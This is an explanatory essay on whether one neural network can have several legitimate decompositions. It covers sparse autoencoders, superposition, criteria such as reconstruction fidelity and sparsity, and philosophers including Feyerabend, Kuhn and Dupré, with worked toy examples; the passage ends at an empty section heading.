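# Constraints on pluralism about neural network decompositions

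## What is a decomposition of a neural network, and why can one network have several?

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many stages of multiplication and addition, called layers. In a language model, the first list encodes a piece of text and the last encodes a prediction of the next word. Training sets the multipliers, called weights or parameters, by automatically adjusting them many times to improve the outputs. So an engineer can read every number inside a language model without knowing how it picks a word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on this problem, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the mismatch between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

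Mechanistic interpretability tries to close the gap. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's usual procedure as three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, then test the hypothesis. The first step produces a decomposition, a way of writing the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) or its weights as a combination of simpler parts. The other two steps depend on the decomposition because researchers must settle what the parts are before they can test a claim about one.

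Researchers keep decomposing the same network into different parts, though. Pluralists hold that more than one of these decompositions can be legitimate. The view needs limits, because some decompositions are surely junk, and pluralists must be able to say which ones and why.

### Activations, directions and superposition

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes these lists as input, computes an update and adds it to them. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks then process each token's list separately.

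Weights stay fixed once training ends, but activations change with every input. The activation at a given point in the network is a list of *d* numbers, which one can treat as an arrow in a *d*-dimensional space called the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the *d* numbers. To measure how strongly an activation points along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products.

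Researchers first tried dividing networks into neurons, attention heads and layers, but these made poor units, so they turned to directions. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, and they interpret the evidence from experiments on whole layers as a sign that layers are too coarse.

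Superposition is the leading explanation for why single neurons often respond to several concepts. For example, a layer might have only two neurons while three concepts matter for the output. Training could assign the concepts three arrows spread evenly round a circle: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). When only A is present, the activation measures 1 along A's arrow and −0.5 along the other two, so a rule that ignores negative readings gets the right answer. When A and B are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the rule still picks out the right concepts, though the signal is weaker. When all three are present, the arrows cancel to zero and the information is lost. The scheme works as long as few concepts occur together. The first neuron is hard to interpret on its own because its value changes with A, B and C.

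The superposition hypothesis says that real networks do this with far more features than dimensions, giving each feature its own nearly perpendicular direction. ("Feature" here means one part in a decomposition of activations, usually a direction, whether or not that part is real.) It remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons don't prove it, and they cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemanticity arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Some concepts do seem to correspond to straight directions, as the hypothesis assumes, but Sharkey and colleagues cite results showing that, in at least some models, not all of them do.

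Even if we grant that the parts of an activation are directions, the same activation can be divided in more than one way. The vector (3, 4) equals 3 × (1, 0) plus 4 × (0, 1), and it also equals 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both are exact, but the first uses two parts and the second uses one. No operation in the residual stream singles out the individual neurons' axes, so the architecture gives no reason to prefer the first version, which lies along those axes. Any method that returns one particular set of parts must therefore add its own criterion for choosing them.

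### The sparse autoencoder

The preference behind the most popular method is for few parts at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, with only a few of the zⱼ above zero.

Each dⱼ is a direction in the dictionary, the same for every input, and each zⱼ measures how strongly that direction is present in this activation. In practice there is also a constant term. The dictionary normally has far more directions (*m*) than the activation space has dimensions (*d*), which leaves room for superposition. To get zⱼ, the SAE takes a weighted sum of the entries of *x* using learned weights, adds a learned number and replaces any negative result with zero.

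Training adjusts the directions and weights to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + … + zₘ‖dₘ‖)

Here x̂ is the sum that the SAE produces. The first term is the squared distance between that sum and the real activation, so it penalizes bad reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of the active directions, each multiplied by the direction's length ‖dⱼ‖, so it penalizes using many of them. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Without the factor ‖dⱼ‖, training could make every zⱼ tiny and every dⱼ long, which would leave the sum unchanged and the penalty close to zero.

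The penalty adds up the strengths of the active directions instead of counting them. A count doesn't change when a strength changes slightly, so training can't use it to adjust the strengths. Adding up the strengths, however, pushes them all down, even for features that are plainly present. Newer variants try to avoid this. TopK SAEs keep the *k* largest strengths and set the rest to zero, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a cut-off for each feature.

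The best-known large example is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic. It describes three SAEs trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token on average, and their sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

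One of the live features, number 31,164,353, fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. This is an impressive find, since the SAE's loss has no term for meaning. The loss also doesn't measure whether the network uses the feature's direction, so that question needs separate evidence. Templeton and colleagues offer some by changing features and observing what the model writes, but they also say that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether features faithfully capture the model's computation.

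### Relatives of the SAE, and decomposing weights

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output as a sparse sum of directions. Its parts therefore describe a step of computation rather than the activations at one point in the network. A crosscoder uses one shared set of feature strengths to reconstruct activations at several layers or in several models, with a separate direction per feature for each layer or model. This makes it suitable for features that persist from layer to layer.

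Other researchers decompose the weights instead of the activations. They object, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, that activations pass through the network's mechanisms but aren't the mechanisms. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed treating each mechanism as a vector in the space of all the weights, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) developed the idea further. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

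Bushnaq and colleagues look for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should barely change the output. They call components that meet all these conditions strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but note in a footnote that this assumes networks outside toy examples have such mechanisms.

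### Five choices that change the answer

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, gives an idea of how many decompositions one network can have. At each of four layers in each model, it provides residual stream SAEs in four dictionary sizes, from about 16,000 features to a million, each at three sparsity settings (10, 50 or 150 active features). That makes twelve dictionaries for the same activations, not counting reruns with other random seeds, versions tuned for the chat model, transcoders and crosscoders. Each of the following choices can change which parts come out.

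The first is dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can hold six features, one per colour and one per shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can hold nine, one per combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activation perfectly. But suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, each present at strength 1. The sparsity penalty is then 2λ with six features and about 1.41λ with nine, so training favours the combinations.

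Something similar happens in real models. Leask and colleagues found an "Einstein" feature in an SAE trained on GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, that decomposed into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller SAEs' reconstruction, so the larger SAEs had not only split the same features more finely but also captured information that the smaller ones had missed altogether.

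The result also depends on the sparsity setting, usually reported as L0, the average number of active features per input. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a test on a toy model with known true features, of which an average of 11 were active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered those features exactly. An SAE with an L0 of 18 still got many features right but mixed others together. One with an L0 of 5 blended features that tended to occur together, which corrupted every feature it learned. Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model, or whether there is one.

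The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point for training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP block of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. These differences are harder to dismiss than differences caused by dictionary size or sparsity, because a researcher may have a reason to want a larger or sparser dictionary but has no reason to prefer one seed to another.

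The fourth choice is the training data. The post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The SAEs differ only in the text that researchers ran through the model to train them. Earlier work had found a single direction connected with the model's refusals. According to the post, the SAE trained on ordinary web text could not reconstruct that direction from a few interpretable features, while the one trained on chat data did better.

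The last choice is whether to decompose activations or weights. Two dictionaries for the same layer offer competing lists of the same kind of thing, but a direction in activation space and a component of the weights are different kinds of thing. Both kinds of decomposition could therefore be right, even if activations and weights each have only one correct decomposition, just as a list of a factory's products doesn't contradict a list of its machines.

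### Four criteria and four positions

Researchers often judge a decomposition by four criteria. Reconstruction fidelity is how closely the parts, put back together, match the original activations or the network's original output. Sparsity means that only a few parts are active on any one input. Success under causal intervention means that changing a part inside the running network changes the output as the proposed account of that part predicts. Stability means that a method returns the same parts when rerun. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measures stability for each SAE feature as the probability that a similar one reappears in an independently trained SAE. How many decompositions each criterion rules out is a matter for theory and experiment, and some rule out fewer than one would hope.

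There are also four positions on what a decomposition that does well on such tests amounts to. For example, people holding any of the four could accept every measurement that Templeton and colleagues took of the Golden Gate Bridge direction and still describe the direction differently from those holding the others.

Monism is the view that exactly one decomposition of a network is correct. A monist would say that a direction either is or isn't one of the model's true units, and that any dictionary that implies otherwise is wrong. Many researchers hoped to find what Leask and colleagues call "canonical" units, a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Leask and colleagues doubt that sparse autoencoders find such a set and are unsure whether one exists.

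Pluralism is the view that more than one decomposition of the same network can be legitimate, though not every one is. Barez and colleagues come close to it when they advise treating SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition". A pluralist would say that a given direction is a genuine part of the model, that a dictionary dividing the same activations differently may also be correct, and that some dictionaries are wrong.

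An instrumentalist judges a decomposition by its usefulness and makes no claim about what the network contains. Paulo and Belrose lean this way when they conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a full list of the features the model truly uses. An instrumentalist would say that the bridge direction is good for spotting and steering talk of the bridge, without claiming that the model contains that direction.

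According to relativism, whether a decomposition is correct depends on a set of standards, and those standards are no better than rival ones. A relativist would say that a particular direction is part of the model by the standards of people who train sparse autoencoders but not by other standards, and that neither side is mistaken.

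## What must a pluralist rule out to avoid "anything goes"?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue for the permissive half of pluralism, that one network can have several legitimate decompositions. They draw on how biologists explain living things.

Williams and colleagues object to the ambition that Sharkey and colleagues describe as "carving neural networks at their joints", which implies that a network has one natural decomposition, whatever a researcher wants to explain. They argue that this assumption affects how researchers read their own results. When a larger dictionary splits one feature into several finer ones, people tend to see a problem, because they have no principled way to choose between the coarse version and the fine one. If there is no single right level of detail, the split is much less worrying.

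Their alternative starts from the philosophical idea of a mechanism, a set of parts and activities that together produce some phenomenon. Biologists find mechanisms at many levels. A neuron's firing is one step in a brain circuit, and the firing is itself produced by ion channels, the tiny gates in the neuron's membrane. Neither level is more real than the other. Which one matters depends largely on the researcher's goal, and for neural networks Williams and colleagues mention controlling outputs, understanding generalisation (how a model copes with inputs unlike its training data) and detecting deception. They conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports "causal understanding, prediction, and intervention across different research contexts", rather than by how well it mirrors the network's one real structure.

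The biology works well as an argument about levels. Ion channels make up the neuron, so accounts of both can be right, and a small dictionary's "blue" may relate to a larger dictionary's "blue square" in a similar way. The argument works less well for the mismatched SAEs that Paulo and Belrose got by changing only the random seed. Neither SAE's features make up the other's, so levels don't explain why both should count as right. To cover that case, Williams and colleagues need a stronger view they also mention, explanatory pluralism, which holds that scientists may need several models that cut across one another. That view is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) treats models of different aspects of a thing as unproblematic, much like a road map and a rainfall map of the same country, but models that make conflicting assumptions about the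 same thing are a difficulty for anyone who thinks science describes the world.

A pluralist who accepts the stronger view still needs a way to decide which decompositions fail. Judging decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention ranks them, but doesn't set a threshold for rejecting any. It is also unclear how to judge a decomposition that does well on one of these criteria and badly on another. For example, a direction might respond reliably to French text, which makes it useful for prediction, but adding it to the activations might not make the model write French. One reader could keep that direction and another could reject it, both appealing to the same standard.

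A company that wants to steer a chatbot and a regulator who wants to catch it lying might sensibly prefer different dictionaries, but a pluralist can't accept every purpose, because then every decomposition would pass. Even a dictionary of random directions is useful for checking whether tests distinguish good decompositions from bad ones. Requiring causal success only partly solves this because, under certain assumptions, any network provably matches any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complex.

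### What Feyerabend meant

Philosophers of science call pluralism without limits "anything goes", a slogan from Paul Feyerabend's *Against Method* (1975). According to *The Relativistic Legacy of Kuhn and Feyerabend*, he argued in the book that scientists had at some point violated every rule of scientific method, and that some of these violations were justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* traces the idea to late 1967. Feyerabend had been criticising falsificationism, the view that scientists should try to refute their theories, and he generalised from its limits to those of all methodological rules.

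One of his main examples was Galileo, whose opponents believed that real motion is always noticeable. Nobody notices the Earth moving, and a stone dropped from a tower seems to fall straight down. Kusch's *Epistemological Anarchism Meets Epistemic Voluntarism* describes how Galileo had to persuade people that the stone also moves with the Earth as it turns and travels round the Sun, though they could not observe this motion. A scientist who followed a strict rule of trusting plain observation would have sided with Galileo's opponents.

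Kusch points out that "anything goes", taken literally, is false as a description, since some courses of action are silly, self-defeating or physically impossible. It also fails as advice, because a rule has to distinguish between courses of action.

On a more charitable reading, "anything goes" is Feyerabend's retort to someone who insists that one method must bind all scientists at all times. If every rule has had justified exceptions, "anything goes" is the only principle loose enough to fit the whole history of science. On this reading, Feyerabend himself believed only that every rule of method may sometimes be broken. Lloyd (1996) recalls that he compared the anarchist, as he called himself, to an undercover agent who plays along with Reason in order to weaken its authority. Kusch goes further and treats Feyerabend's anarchism as an attitude more than a thesis. On Kusch's reading, the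 slogan expresses a policy of refusing to fix in advance what scientists may do in new circumstances.

A pluralist about networks can accept the modest reading. "Prefer the dictionary with the lower reconstruction error" is a sensible rule, but it has exceptions, for instance when the lower error comes from using thousands of features at once. Someone who allows those exceptions can still reject a dictionary of random directions.

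Feyerabend's contemporary Thomas Kuhn reached a similar position. In his later work he argued that values scientists share, such as accuracy, simplicity and breadth, guide the choice between theories without dictating it, since one theory may be more accurate and its rival simpler. Setting the sparsity penalty on an SAE involves a similar trade-off, between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. But Kuhn's point is about what scientists can reasonably choose, and a pluralist needs the stronger claim that more than one decomposition can be right. Two researchers may reasonably choose different dictionaries without both dictionaries being right about the network, just as two detectives can reasonably suspect different people on the same evidence and at least one of them may still be wrong.

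### How later pluralists set limits

John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, makes the bolder claim that several classifications of the same things can all be right, a view he calls promiscuous realism. One of his examples in *Disorder* (Dupré, 2025) is the carpenter's category of cedar. Carpenters group these trees together because their wood resists rot, though botanists place them in quite separate genera. Biologists also disagree among themselves, and by current estimates use more than two dozen concepts of species. Dupré thinks these groupings can overlap and still be real, since they reflect properties the organisms have.

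Dupré (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, defended pluralism about biological classification against the suggestion that it only reflects an unfinished science. He sees no good reason to expect evolutionary, ecological and morphological classifications to converge on the same groups. He bases this on evidence about organisms, such as how genetically isolated populations are from one another, so the plurality comes from the living world as well as from the people classifying it.

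Requiring categories to reflect real properties excludes little on its own. Some animals were born on a Tuesday, but no biologist would bother to group them that way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The stronger part of Dupré's view is that knowing which kind a thing belongs to often helps people predict how it will behave. The encyclopedia also gives the example of an invented category, "gold-or-tiger". One can learn a lot about gold and a lot about tigers, but very little about things that are one or the other, because gold and tigers have little in common whatever method one chooses.

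Kellert, Longino and Waters (2006), in the essay collection *Scientific Pluralism*, set a different sort of limit. They hold that some phenomena, though not necessarily all, require several accounts because the world is complex and any representation has limits. Hull notes in his review of the book that they leave it to empirical results whether a given part of the world needs more than one account, so a researcher can't accept a second account merely because pluralism is a respectable philosophy.

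Pluralists can fail to set enough limits without noticing. The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty defends pluralism about epistemic stances, which are roughly sets of attitudes towards how to inquire and what to believe in. *Stance Pluralism, Scientology, and the Problem of Relativism* replies to him and concludes that his view can't exclude stances that license pseudoscience, such as the practices of Scientology. It proposes adding a constraint for ranking stances. Chakravartty didn't intend his view to allow such stances, so it isn't enough for a pluralist to declare that some things are ruled out.

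### Relativists exclude things too

Ruling out junk isn't enough to distinguish pluralism from relativism, because serious relativists rule out junk too. Kusch (2020), in *Relativism in the Philosophy of Science*, argues that all defensible forms of relativism reject "anything goes", which he understands as the idea that all scientific results are on a par.

Kusch separates several ideas that people lump together as relativism. One is that a belief is justified only relative to some set of standards. Another is that people can rank sets of standards only by relying on standards of their own. Two much stronger ideas are that all sets of standards are equally valid and that nobody can legitimately judge a practice from outside it. Kusch calls the view that gives priority to these two "vulgar relativism", and he reports that most self-declared relativists reject both. That leaves them free to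 criticise other people's standards and to learn from them.

A relativist can reject a dictionary of random directions because it reconstructs a network's activations badly and supports no useful intervention. She would add that good reconstruction and useful interventions are the standards of interpretability researchers, and that no neutral standpoint ranks these standards above all others. She and the pluralist could even agree about which dictionaries to reject. So excluding decompositions, even a great many, doesn't refute relativism.

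The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the boundary between pluralism and "anything goes" as contested, and notes that pluralists who attack "anything goes" are often attacking a strawman. *Notes on a complicated relationship* (2020) claims that the usual strategies for telling the two positions apart fail. Pluralists such as Helen Longino and Hasok Chang have their own accounts of the standards a pluralist can apply, and whether those accounts do better is a separate question. A pluralist therefore has to examine their reasons for rejecting things, not just list what they reject.

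### Three demands on a constraint

**A constraint must exclude some decompositions.** Some plausible rules exclude none. Suppose the rule is that the parts of a decomposition, plus an error term for whatever they miss, must add up exactly to the activation. Take the activation (3, 4) and a dictionary containing one arbitrary direction, (1, 0), which is active at strength 1. The error term is then (2, 4), and the sum is exact. Every other dictionary also passes, because the error term makes up any difference. Requiring a decomposition to be "useful for some purpose" excludes nothing either, as the random dictionary showed. A rule that excluded only a few odd cases would hardly be better, so a pluralist should want a constraint to rule out at least the decompositions that are clearly junk.

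**The reasons for exclusion must be facts about the network.** When a pluralist rejects a decomposition, she means that it gets the network wrong. Her reason must therefore involve the network, just as the reason for rejecting "gold-or-tiger" involves gold and tigers. The analyst's method or choice of data isn't enough. For example, it would be a mistake to accept only dictionaries whose features closely match those from a training run with random seed 1. This rule would exclude many dictionaries and might accept several, but nothing about the network makes seed 1 special. A researcher who had started with seed 2 would have rejected different dictionaries for an equally bad reason.

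Real cases are more mixed. Dupré discusses a computer program that geneticists used to sort people into groups by genetic similarity. The user chooses the number of groups, and the program returns the best clustering it can find with that many. With five groups, the clusters roughly matched the continents. With six, the program also separated out the Kalash, a people of about 4,000 in northwest Pakistan. The user chose the number, but the data influenced which group split off, because the genetic markers carry traces of past migrations. An exclusion based on the number alone ("there are five human groups, so the Kalash aren't one") would fail the demand, even though the clusters do reflect something about people.

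A constraint can be justified in one setting and not in another. In the toy model from *Sparse but Wrong*, the true L0 was known, so there was a factual basis for rejecting an SAE whose L0 was too low. In a real language model, the true L0 isn't known, and requiring a fixed L0 may reflect little more than the researcher's taste.

A rough check is to keep the network fixed and change an arbitrary setting, such as the random seed. If this changes whether a given dictionary passes the test, the result depends on that setting. A second check is to keep the settings fixed and use a different network, such as an untrained one with random weights. If a decomposition of that network passes just as easily, the test isn't detecting anything the original network learned. No test is entirely free of the analyst's choices, so dependence on the network will often be a matter of degree.

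Purposes can still help decide what a decomposition should explain. A map's purpose determines what a cartographer includes, but a map that puts a station on the wrong street is bad for anyone looking for the station. Similarly, a regulator's interest in deception can settle which behaviour needs explaining, but whether changing a proposed part changes that behaviour is a fact about the network. This is better than leaving purposes unrestricted, as Williams and colleagues come close to doing. However, a relativist can accept all of this and add that the regulator's standards are no better than anyone else's, so meeting this demand doesn't resolve the argument with relativists.

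**The pluralist's constraint must allow more than one decomposition.** Otherwise the position is monism. In a toy model whose true features are known, one could require every decomposition to match those features exactly. This would exclude many decompositions on the basis of facts about the model, but it would allow only one. Differences in notation, such as listing the same features in another order or doubling the length of a direction while halving its strength, don't produce additional decompositions.

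Unlike the other two demands, this one can go unmet without counting against the constraint. If a well-grounded constraint leaves only one decomposition, pluralism fails for that network. This fits the view of Kellert and colleagues that only some phenomena need several accounts. A pluralist who loosened such a constraint just to readmit a second decomposition would be excluding and admitting decompositions for reasons unrelated to the network.

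## How much do accurate reconstruction and sparsity rule out?

An SAE's training loss rewards close reconstruction and few active features. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting one against the other, and they count a method as better if it reconstructs activations more closely with the same number of active features. A pluralist might hope that the decompositions worth rejecting are the ones that do badly on this comparison.

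### Measuring reconstruction

The usual score is explained variance, which compares the size of the errors with how much the activations vary to begin with:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation. Suppose the average squared distance from x is 50 to x̄ and 5 to x̂. The explained variance is then 1 − 5/50 = 90%. It would be 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for a method that always returned x̄.

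Another option is to replace the real activation at one layer with its reconstruction, run the later layers as normal, and check how much worse the model gets at predicting the next word. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

Papers often convert the damage into a percentage called loss recovered. Suppose the loss is 3.5 for the intact model, 10.5 with the activations set to zero and 3.64 with the reconstruction. Zeroing adds 7 points and the reconstruction avoids 6.86 of them, so it recovers 98%. If setting the activations to x̄ instead raised the loss only to 7, the same reconstruction would recover 96%. Real scores also depend on this choice. Leask and colleagues list both versions for eight SAEs trained on GPT-2, and the smallest, with 768 features, recovers 91.5% when the baseline is zero and 87.6% when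 it is x̄.

Explained variance can be high even when the reconstruction is useless to the network. If activations have a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along a perpendicular one, and later layers depend only on the second, a decomposition containing just the first direction explains 99% of the variance but loses everything the network uses. Running the network with the reconstruction in place of the original activations would reveal the failure. This is the better test for a pluralist whose reasons for accepting a decomposition must be facts about the network, but it averages over a lot of text, so it barely registers errors that matter only in rare situations.

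### Perfect reconstruction is easy

Neither score separates decompositions that reconstruct perfectly, and there are infinitely many of those. One can take any *d* directions that span the activation space and make them the columns of a matrix M. Such a matrix has an inverse, so for every activation

x = M(M⁻¹x).

M⁻¹x gives the strengths, and multiplying them by M reconstructs x exactly. The explained variance is therefore 100%, and the output loss doesn't change because the later layers receive the same input as before.

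M can be a matrix of random numbers, since such a matrix has an inverse with probability 1. So a dictionary of random directions, the standard example of junk, has perfect fidelity. An SAE doesn't allow negative strengths, but adding the opposite of each direction to the dictionary solves that. Fidelity therefore excludes only decompositions that leave something out. Among complete bases, it doesn't meet the demand that a constraint exclude something.

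Most SAEs leave out some of the variance, up to 35% for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Some of that remainder may be noise that later layers ignore, but some of it is information that the dictionary has no feature for. Leask and colleagues found a feature for the phrase "make sure" in a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features, while the SAE with 768 features had no similar feature. The smaller SAE's average squared error was 2.70 on inputs where that feature was inactive and 3.29 where it was active. The larger SAE's error was also higher where the feature was active, but the increase was only half as large. The remainder may also contain structure that no sum of directions would capture well. *Sparse but Wrong* cites work by Engels and others suggesting that SAE errors may be partly nonlinear.

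An incomplete dictionary can still be accurate about the features it lists. Two dictionaries that each explain 80% of the variance may miss different things, and a pluralist has no reason to reject either. But she can't use an incomplete dictionary to show that something is absent. If an auditor looks for a feature connected with lying and doesn't find one, it may be in the variance the dictionary doesn't explain.

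### Counting the parts

Sparsity rules out far more. Take the three arrows used earlier to explain superposition, A at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, all of length 1. Suppose exactly one of them is present at a time, each on a third of inputs. A dictionary of the three arrows describes every activation with one part, so its L0 is 1. The horizontal and vertical axes need one part for A, which lies along the horizontal axis, and two each for B and C, so their L0 is (1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 5/3. If one turns the axes by 45 degrees, no arrow lies along either, and the L0 is 2. (An axis can have a negative strength here, because two directions couldn't reach the whole plane otherwise.)

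Almost every pair of axes scores 2, and no pair scores below 4/3. The only dictionaries that score 1 are those that include all three arrows, whatever their lengths. Sparsity therefore rules out nearly all the dictionaries that reconstruct the activations accurately, because the network's activations lie along three lines.

Now let A and B sometimes fire together, so that A alone, B alone, C alone, and A with B each make up a quarter of inputs. The three-arrow dictionary now has an L0 of (1 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.25. But A + B is an arrow of length 1, pointing at 60 degrees. Adding it to the dictionary as a fourth direction, AB, brings the L0 back to 1.

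| Dictionary (all reconstruct perfectly) | L0, one arrow at a time | L0, A and B together on a quarter of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1.25 |
| A, B, C, AB | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal and vertical axes | 1.67 | 1.75 |
| Axes turned by 45 degrees | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the network handles A and B separately, with one later neuron responding to A, another responding to B, and nothing responding to the pair. AB then matches nothing the network does, yet the dictionary that contains it is sparser and reconstructs equally well. The SAE's training penalty also falls, from 1.25λ to λ. Allowing negative strengths wouldn't help, because A + B equals −C, so A and B together could be described as the opposite of C.

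A pluralist could defend AB as a second legitimate part because the pair occurs on a quarter of inputs, which is reasonable for a description of the activations. But sparsity ranks the second dictionary above the first. A pluralist who rejected every dictionary with an L0 above 1.1 would keep the one with the spurious part and reject the one that matches the network's own processing.

Even with a fixed dictionary, there can be more than one sparse description of an activation. With the four-arrow dictionary, an SAE that allows two active features could reconstruct A + B exactly using either AB alone or A and B together. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves more generally that, for some dictionaries, any sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs. The paper also shows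 that feature strengths become nearly unique if, among other things, the reconstruction error is low and the directions active on any two inputs are close to perpendicular.

### Dictionary size and feature splitting

In a real model, the sparsity reward shows up as feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite an example from earlier work, in which a feature for base64 text (data written as ordinary characters) split in a larger SAE into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

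Reconstruction error and sparsity alone give no reason to stop enlarging the dictionary. Across the eight GPT-2 SAEs, as the dictionary grows from 3,072 to 98,304 features, the L0 stays between 42 and 44 while the average squared error falls from 1.89 to 1.14. In the limit, a dictionary with a separate direction for every activation in the data would score perfectly on both criteria, with an L0 of 1 and zero error, but it would be only a list of the data.

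Some of the improvement is real, since larger SAEs also pick up information that smaller ones miss. To tell new features from finer versions of old ones, Leask and colleagues compared each feature in a larger GPT-2 SAE with its closest match in a smaller one. They counted a feature as new if the cosine similarity (1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was below 0.7. Adding the other features to the smaller SAE usually increased its error until the researchers removed the smaller SAE's features that they duplicated. The researchers chose the 0.7 threshold through exploratory analysis and used 0.4 for Google's Gemma 2.

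"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" also trained an SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of another SAE. The new SAE described each feature with about four parts from a dictionary of 2,304, and split "Einstein" into science, fame and Germany. Given a set of parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may contain much more than those parts. The test also rewards sparsity, and it can't show whether the network uses "Einstein" or its parts.

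Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. This is sensible advice for SAE users, but a pluralist can't reject a dictionary as wrong about the network just because its size suits a different task. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) treat dictionary size, sparsity and thresholds for explained variance as cutoffs that the analysis tool imposes. Training also produces a cutoff, because a network with limited resources learns structure only down to some level of detail. They argue that a good tool would match its cutoff to the network's. This would give the pluralist a factual basis for rejecting some dictionaries, but Greenspan and colleagues are proposing a research programme and don't yet have a way to find the network's cutoff.

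### When the L0 is wrong

A dictionary with the wrong features can reconstruct activations better than the correct dictionary at the same sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using the toy model with 50 known features and 11 active on average. The correct dictionary, limited to 5 active features, had an average squared error of 4.88 on 100,000 activations. The SAE trained with the same limit had an error of 2.73, although all its features were corrupted. Many researchers assume that a sparser dictionary is always at least as good if it reconstructs well enough, but a researcher who compared these two on the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity would have discarded the correct one.

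The cause is easiest to see in their smaller model, which has five features, two of them active on average. One feature, the companion, tends to occur alongside each of the others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct dictionary, set its L0 slightly too low, at 1.8, and continued training. The SAE's latents for the other four features each picked up a little of the companion's direction. With too few active latents to represent every feature present, the SAE reduces its average error by adding some of the companion's direction whenever one of the others is active. When they made the companion tend not to occur with the other four, those latents picked up a negative amount of its direction. They also prove that when the L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training won't settle there from any starting point.

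They propose a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the true features. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of directions in the dictionary. Mixing features makes directions overlap, so this average should be lowest near the right L0, and in the toy model it was. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average jumped when the L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs near that point were also the best at predicting labelled properties of text from a few features. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, which suggests they are too sparse.

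This measure at least gives a reason based on the activations, and it works on the arrows. The average is 0.5 for A, B and C, and it rises to 0.58 with AB. But the horizontal and vertical axes score a perfect 0 because they are perpendicular, so the measure is no use on its own. It is meant for comparing SAEs of the same size at different L0s. *Sparse but Wrong* recommends it only for ruling out a clearly wrong L0, because the average is sometimes nearly flat over a wide range of L0s. The paper also suggests that one setting may be too low for some features and too high for others. A bigger worry for a pluralist is that the toy model assumes a single list of true, perpendicular features. If a language model has no such list, it may not have a correct L0 either.

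### Choosing the shortest description

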